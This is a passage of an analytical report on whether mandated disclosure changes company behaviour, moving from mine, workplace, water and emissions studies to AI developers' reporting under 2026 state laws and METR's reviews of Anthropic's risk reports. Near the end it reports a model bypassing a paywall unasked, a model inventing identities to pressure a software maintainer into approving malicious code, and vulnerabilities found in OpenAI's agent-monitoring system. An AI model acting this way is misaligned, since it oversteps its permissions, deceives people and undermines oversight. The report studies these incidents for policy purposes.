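Researchers can't be sure how much of the decline the inventory caused, because nobody had collected comparable figures before it began and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Factories also estimate their own releases. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always show up in the readings.

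A 2010 rule on mine safety is a better test of publicity because it required no new information. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act made mine owners that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) include their safety violations in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up the violations on a government website, but few people visited it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 affected owners with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. After the rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Coal mines under the rule also produced less per hour worked, which raised their labor costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue.

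Investors probably account for part of the change. When inspectors find an imminent danger, the rule also requires most of these owners to announce it within four business days. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices fell an average of 0.41 percent around such announcements, and that mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Investors reacted less when a citation appeared only on the government website.

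The main weakness is that public anger might have pushed large companies to improve even without the rule, which Congress passed after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. SEC-registered owners and other owners responded to that law in the same way, which makes public anger a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

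Publicity had a much larger effect in a study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began systematically sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers whose fines reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment, because an employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000 but more likely to appear in the newspaper.

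Most employers had little to fear from fines alone. According to an earlier draft (Johnson 2017), OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of 8 million workplaces in 2016, and the average OSHA inspection between 2009 and 2013 led to about $4,600 in penalties. Multiplying that inspection rate by the average penalty gives an expected penalty of roughly $43 per workplace a year.

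The draft also shows how Johnson reached his main result. He looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same industry and within 5 kilometers of a fined employer. Inspectors found about 0.45 fewer violations at these neighbors when the employer's fine was just above the cutoff for a press release than when it was just below. OSHA didn't follow the cutoff strictly, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release OSHA sent, a 73 percent drop from the average of 2.36 among neighbors of employers just below the cutoff. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also became rarer.

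The published article equates one press release with 210 additional inspections. The draft gave a figure of 40 or more, which it called conservative, so the comparison depends heavily on assumptions. Company lawyers told OSHA's former director that their clients worried more about being named in a press release than about the fine, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

Johnson found an improvement only where unions were strong. He infers that employers expected workers to use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article, warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make press releases less effective. The study is strong evidence about publicity but weaker evidence about reports that companies write themselves, because the press releases described violations that government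 inspectors had already confirmed.

### Publishing a report or only filing it

In 1996 Congress required water utilities to write annual reports telling their customers about contaminants and violations, starting with 1998. The smallest utilities only have to supply the report on request. Those serving more than 500 people must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those serving at least 10,000 must mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the larger utilities, which had to mail their reports, cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent. They also found that severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

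Because one state might be unusual, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead repeated the analysis with national data from 1990 to 2001 in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022). They matched utilities that had similar characteristics and records before the law but faced different requirements. Health violations fell by about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted at least the first four years. Mailing the report or posting it online had no reliable additional effect.

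Pressure from customers probably doesn't explain this change. A household can't switch to another water company, and it drinks perhaps 3 percent of the water it uses, so a family that turns to bottled water costs the utility almost nothing. The utilities' response also didn't vary with customers' income or politics, as it might have if angry voters were behind it. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned from preparing the reports and improved their processes.

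They reached that conclusion mostly by ruling out alternatives, because they had no data on what utilities changed. Utilities had to test their water and tell regulators about violations long before 1998, so the annual report required little new measurement. Managers may simply have disliked sending their customers a list of violations.

Greenhouse gas reporting separates the effect of measurement from the effect of publication more clearly. Under an EPA program, thousands of American industrial sites began measuring their emissions in January 2010 and had to submit their first reports by September 30, 2011. The EPA published the figures on January 11, 2012. Tomar compared these sites with Canadian ones, which had been reporting publicly for years. After publication, emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9 percent relative to those at the Canadian sites. He found no significant reduction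 before publication, when companies were measuring their emissions and reporting them only to the EPA.

Companies seem to have used the figures to compare themselves with their rivals, a practice Tomar calls benchmarking. Sites made larger cuts in 2012 if the newly published 2010 data showed they were dirtier than similar sites in their state. Their 2011 figures, which rivals couldn't yet see, did not predict the cuts. Companies that often looked up other companies' financial filings also cut emissions by 7.4 percentage points more than the rest.

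Fear of legislation also played a part. Sites in states whose senators had supported climate bills cut emissions by about 5 percent more than other American sites. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Publishing emissions data can therefore influence companies through competitors and politicians even when ordinary people ignore it.

American power companies and factories were switching to cheap natural gas in these years, which also lowers emissions. Tomar excluded power plants and adjusted for regional gas prices, but such adjustments are never perfect. His result on confidential reporting has further limitations. He had to estimate emissions for 2008 and 2009 statistically because most sites hadn't measured them. The EPA also held the first reports for less than four months before publishing them, so a company that expected publication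 could reasonably have waited to see how it compared with others. And the program didn't limit emissions, so a company that truthfully reported high emissions to the EPA faced no penalty.

### Confidential reports to a regulator that acts

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that companies can respond to reports the public doesn't read. Plants with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and it uses its harshest penalties on the worst polluters.

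Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An honest audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical plant, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, which suggests that some auditors took few measurements or none. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with repeat measurements by independent engineers. Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many of these were only just below it, where they would look plausible.

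The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the real work.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

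Auditors at these plants were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked at both groups of plants in the same year and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with most of the reduction in water pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the plants' expectation that the regulator would now receive reliable reports. The regulator had the same powers over both groups, but honest audits made heavy polluters more likely to face a penalty, so the change fits Becker's model.

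The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and limiting the influence of a few extreme readings reduces the estimated average cut to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell which one mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began.

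### Misreporting and convenient thresholds

Even accurate readings can mislead if a company controls how many it takes. Under the federal bacteria rule of the 1990s, a large water system broke the law in any month when more than 5 percent of its samples contained coliform bacteria. A utility that found bacteria in three of 40 samples, or 7.5 percent, was in violation. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, the rate fell to 5 percent and it no longer broke the rule, though the water was no safer. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that utilities sampled strategically to avoid violations, and Baker and colleagues could not rule this out in their national data. They also cite a 2011 federal audit, which estimated that states correctly reported to the EPA only 76 percent of health violations and 16 percent of failures to monitor.

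Some companies avoid a reporting duty by staying too small for it. After Congress tightened financial reporting in 2002, companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares got extra time to comply with the most expensive new requirement. Researchers found that some companies near that line invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, which kept them below it. Similarly, a factory can stop reporting a chemical to the Toxics Release Inventory once its use falls just below a threshold, and its releases then look like zero. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts.

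A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Biden's order, would encourage the same behavior. A developer could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have to report it. OSHA avoided this problem by telling only its own staff about the cutoff for press releases, and Johnson found no cluster of fines just below it. An agency can use a secret cutoff to decide which companies to publicize after an inspection, but companies need to know a reporting threshold in advance to determine whether they have to report.

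### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers rely far too much on disclosure rules, which usually fail to inform people or improve their decisions and often harm the people they are supposed to help. They blame the politics that make such rules attractive, the weak incentives of those who must disclose, and readers' inability to use what they receive. Nobody has time to study every mortgage form, privacy policy and medical consent sheet. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

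Disclosure can also take the place of a rule that would solve the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to ask which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and then choose one likely to help. This objection is serious for dangerous products, because a law that makes a company describe a hazard lets politicians say they have acted even though the hazard may remain.

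The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The studies of mines, water and greenhouse gases support this reply. In those cases, a few fund managers, engineers or competitors with a reason to care were enough to make disclosure work, without millions of consumers reading a form. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is much more convincing for consumer notices than for data that specialists use.

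Specialist data can also cause harm if a company can improve its score without improving its work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that these report cards led providers to favor healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. The states had adjusted the death rates for patients' health, but surgeons knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed. An AI developer that reports its own safety tests could similarly choose tests its model is likely to pass.

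### How much carries over to AI developers

Most of the successful programs had readers who could act on the information, figures those readers could compare, and some outside check. Developers' reports under Biden's order had little of any of these.

| Program | Who could read the reports | What readers could compare | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Investors and the public | Citations and fatalities | Government inspectors |
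| OSHA press releases | Workers, neighbors and rivals | Violations and fines | Government inspectors |
| Drinking water | Customers and regulators | Contaminants against legal limits | State regulators |
| Greenhouse gases | Everyone | Tons emitted by each site | The EPA, mainly by computer |
| Gujarat audits | The regulator | Pollution against legal limits | Engineers who repeated some readings |
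| AI reports under Biden's order | Federal officials | Each developer's own tests | No required outside check |

Gujarat is the closest match to confidential AI reporting because its reports also went to a regulator instead of the public. Its plants responded to reports that were accurate and reached a regulator that could shut them down. Confidential AI reports could work the same way if officials verified them and had a credible power to restrict a dangerous model. The greenhouse gas study suggests that filing a report with an agency changes little without those conditions.

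Following up on reports would be easier because there are few developers. OSHA can visit fewer than 1 percent of workplaces a year, but an agency that receives a dozen reports could read every one and question the people who wrote it. The probability of follow-up could therefore be high, and Becker's model predicts that developers will respond strongly if a suspension is also very expensive. But the government would still need checks that don't rely on the developer's honesty.

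The six AI companies that signed the September 2026 accord will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. They have more to lose from a scandal than a small textile factory does, and their boards may want accurate audits, but the auditors will still depend on the companies for future work. The government could collect the fees in a common fund, assign the auditors and have its own testers repeat some of the work. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult because few firms can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those already work for a developer.

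Benchmarking would be harder to reproduce because a model's test score depends on how its developer ran the test, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every factory. Officials could require a common test and privately tell each developer how its result compares with the average. But with only five or six companies in the group, a developer that knew its own score and the average could often guess who was behind. Developers might accept that exposure for results on how well they defend against theft, since they all gain from better practice, but resist it for anything that revealed how they train their models.

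The small number of developers also makes the effects harder to measure. Christensen and colleagues could detect an 11 percent drop in citations because the rule covered mines owned by 151 companies and did not cover many other mines. If a reporting rule made five AI developers 11 percent more careful, no statistical test could distinguish that change from ordinary differences between models.

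## How AI developers have responded to reporting duties

No study has measured how AI developers respond to a reporting rule as carefully as Christensen and colleagues did for mines. Researchers have instead scored what the companies publish, and an outside evaluator has compared one developer's risk reports with its internal records. California has required reports from frontier developers since January 2026. The earliest evidence concerns promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, which they could break without penalty.

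### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 16 companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and help people recognize AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 specific actions and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each one. Two researchers independently marked every company yes or no on every action. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 marks and settled the rest with their colleagues. They often disagreed because the White House's wording was too vague to apply.

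The average company had public evidence for 53 percent of the actions. OpenAI came first with 83 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

| Promised action | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
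| Test for every type of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Labeling AI-generated content was the best area, with an average of 92 percent. Half the companies made no image or audio models, so most of them got full marks without doing anything, but the other half still averaged 84 percent. Protecting model weights was the worst. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. (Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17 and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure is possible with those scores.)

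A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe its security measures. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

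We can't tell from the study whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company described its model's capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

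A broader measure suggests that developers became less open in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

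Those averages aren't directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, in which each company revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 items on average. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the items, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to gather the information themselves for six developers, including Anthropic. Any of these changes could have moved the average.

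Still, the new companies account for only part of the decline. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI appeared in both editions, and all six lost points. Amazon lost 2, Mistral lost 37, and the average loss was 15.5. At least one decline doesn't depend on the scoring method. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computation it had used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

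IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The largest American developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. A ranking may therefore influence the least open companies more than the others, much as the greenhouse gas figures did with the dirtiest factories.

Both studies cover the period before the first state law on frontier models took effect, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of how compulsory reporting affects developers.

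### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify the framework's contents in detail. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

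Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. If they discover a "critical safety incident", they have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the National Law Review, these include a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Under the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

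The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. That is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest of the large developers. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must report incidents but doesn't face this fine. The bill text published by Sidley also prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

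New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table lists its terms, as The Paypers described them in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the higher fine for repeat violations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
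| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If a large developer discovers an incident covered by both laws on January 4, 2027, it has until about January 7 to report to New York and until January 19 to report to California. It will probably write one report in time for New York and send the same text to both states, so the shorter deadline would determine when both receive it.

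Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require such audits. Neither California nor New York requires an outside party to confirm that a developer's practices match its framework.

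### Frameworks and incidents in 2026

The duty to publish a framework changed less than it might seem, because the largest developers already published one. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) acknowledges this on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but argues that a legal duty was still necessary because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

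California's SB 53 gave large developers' safety promises legal force, since the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

Anthropic announced the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on February 24, eight weeks after the law took effect (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy set out the safeguards a model would need at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge to pause, and that one executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

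Anthropic also promised more reporting. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has sections on regular risk reports, redactions and outside reviews. The company had loosened a limit on its own conduct while agreeing to disclose more about that conduct. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn of this kind of trade when lawmakers choose disclosure over a stricter rule. Anthropic gave a reason other than SB 53 for loosening the limit, and competition between developers is enough to explain the change, so it does not show that the law made the company afraid to keep a strict promise.

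Outsiders know much less about incident reports. Developers submit them through a confidential portal, and the law doesn't require Cal OES to publish anonymized summaries until 2027. Some incidents that became public in 2026 probably aren't covered by the law. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to two of these, both of which Anthropic acknowledged. In one, Claude got around a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. In the other, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code.

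Neither case is known to have injured anyone, and in the second the model deceived an outsider rather than its developer. SB 53 sets a high threshold for incident reports so that minor ones don't overwhelm officials, as reports from banks overwhelm the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. But a developer could have a year of alarming near misses without having to file an incident report with California.

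Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, but those suits concern its marketing claims, so they aren't evidence of how a state would treat a missed or misleading safety report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented case of an expert reader checking what a developer discloses. The reader was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 automating research and development. According to METR's updated review (2026), Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on evidence it hadn't published.

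METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An official who checked only that the company had filed a report on time would not have learned any of this.

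The next review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

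METR then got much closer access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. They took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

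This access showed that a public report can be more reassuring than the private version it is based on. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

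Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, and the company also wrote privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the company had set its warning threshold at a factor of two, so readers needed to know how close it was to that threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it protects statements a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a prosecutor would struggle to win a case over a sentence that matched the company's best estimate.

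The full study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on November 5, 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic's main composite of benchmark scores improved 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, and other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

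Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could say where a redaction mattered, which is better than leaving gaps unmarked, but it noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

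### The November statement about the threshold

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for crossing the threshold. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

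In a securities filing at the beginning of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

The order of events doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had to review METR's text before publication to redact it, so the dates don't show who reached which conclusion first. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a separate reason to disclose the risk. New results from a model in training could also have led to the same statement, and Anthropic may have had several of these reasons.

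### Developers' objections

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. This is a serious argument even for people who care only about safety, because a published report that helped every competitor speed up its research would increase the danger it described.

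The argument justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from every official. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. SB 53 similarly lets a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify what it removed and keep the original for five years.

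The work of reporting is a weaker objection for the largest companies. METR's study took the equivalent of about six months' work by one person, plus the time of the staff it interviewed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected its 2024 rule to take each company even less time. The main burden may fall on the few people who understand the risks well enough to write about them. A developer could reasonably complain if its safety researchers had to prepare slightly different documents for three states. That is a good reason for the states to accept a common form, but it doesn't show that one good report would take too much work.

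Critics of disclosure rules also worry that companies will do only the minimum needed to comply. If a law doesn't specify what a good framework contains, a company can comply with a poor one, and developers already publish a lot of information that outsiders can't use. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report safety and capability tests but often leave out the details someone would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

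The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed list of tests might be obsolete within a year, yet companies would still have to run it. METR's reviews suggest that a better remedy for box-ticking is a reviewer who judges a report's argument as well as its form. Illinois's audits could provide that kind of review if the auditors have enough access and don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

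Compulsory rules might also make voluntary reports less frank. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that the company's August document revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose. Lawyers who expect a state to examine every sentence may advise a company to leave such material out. States could reduce that risk with the kind of protection that aviation regulators give pilots.

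### Why the cause of a change is hard to identify

In 2026, Anthropic became subject to SB 53, prepared to go public, fought the Pentagon in court and received the June export-control letter. It also signed the September Joint Commitment, and its customers were asking about safety. Any of these could have led it to disclose more. OpenAI and Google faced many of the same pressures.

The mine researchers had a comparison group that the rule didn't cover, but SB 53 began to apply to every leading American developer on the same day. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group because they operate under different laws and often publish their model weights. The New York and Illinois laws won't provide a good one either, since they will mostly cover the same companies as SB 53.

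Companies can also change their practices before a law takes effect, because the bill is public. And legislators often copy what companies already do, as California did with frameworks, so the fact that most developers have a framework is not evidence that the law worked. Wan and colleagues found slightly higher transparency scores among companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, but transparent companies may be more willing to sign.

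The cause of a change is easier to trace when an outsider points out a specific error and the company fixes it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, although METR hasn't verified this. If OpenAI's account is right, the review almost certainly sped up those fixes. It would be much harder to show that a year of reviews made a company more cautious about releasing models.

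### Data that would help

Researchers could learn more by scoring the same companies on the same questions every year and separating the items a law requires from those it doesn't. Suppose that between 2025 and 2027 the average score rises from 40 to 70 on items SB 53 requires and from 40 to 45 on the rest. A general increase in openness could explain about 5 points of the rise on the required items, leaving 25 that the law might explain. The comparison items would need careful selection. Training data, for example, would be a bad choice because California's AB 2013 already covers it.

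Dated internal records would be better evidence of motive. They could show, for example, that a company approved a new biological test in March 2025 to satisfy a large customer, not because of a law that took effect in January 2026. State officials could ask developers when they adopted each practice in their framework and why, then check a sample of the answers against emails and meeting notes. The documents matter more than the answers because companies will tend to credit their own good intentions.

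Incident counts, like the crash totals for automated vehicles, will mean little without a measure of how thoroughly each company looked for incidents. Cal OES could collect the number of agent tasks each developer monitored along with its incident reports, and publish combined figures without naming the developers.

The unredacted documents that developers must keep under SB 53 could also be used to test whether inspection makes public reports more accurate. An attorney general could give a few experts both versions of each report and ask them to mark every point where the public version is more reassuring. If the experts marked fewer points in reports published after the state announced these comparisons, the announcement would be a likely cause, especially if the companies had no other reason to become more candid at the time.

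Illinois could run a stronger test if officials can choose the order of the first audits. They could draw lots to decide which developers go first in 2028 and compare them with those still waiting. Because so few companies would take part, auditors would also need to record each problem they found and how long the developer took to fix it.
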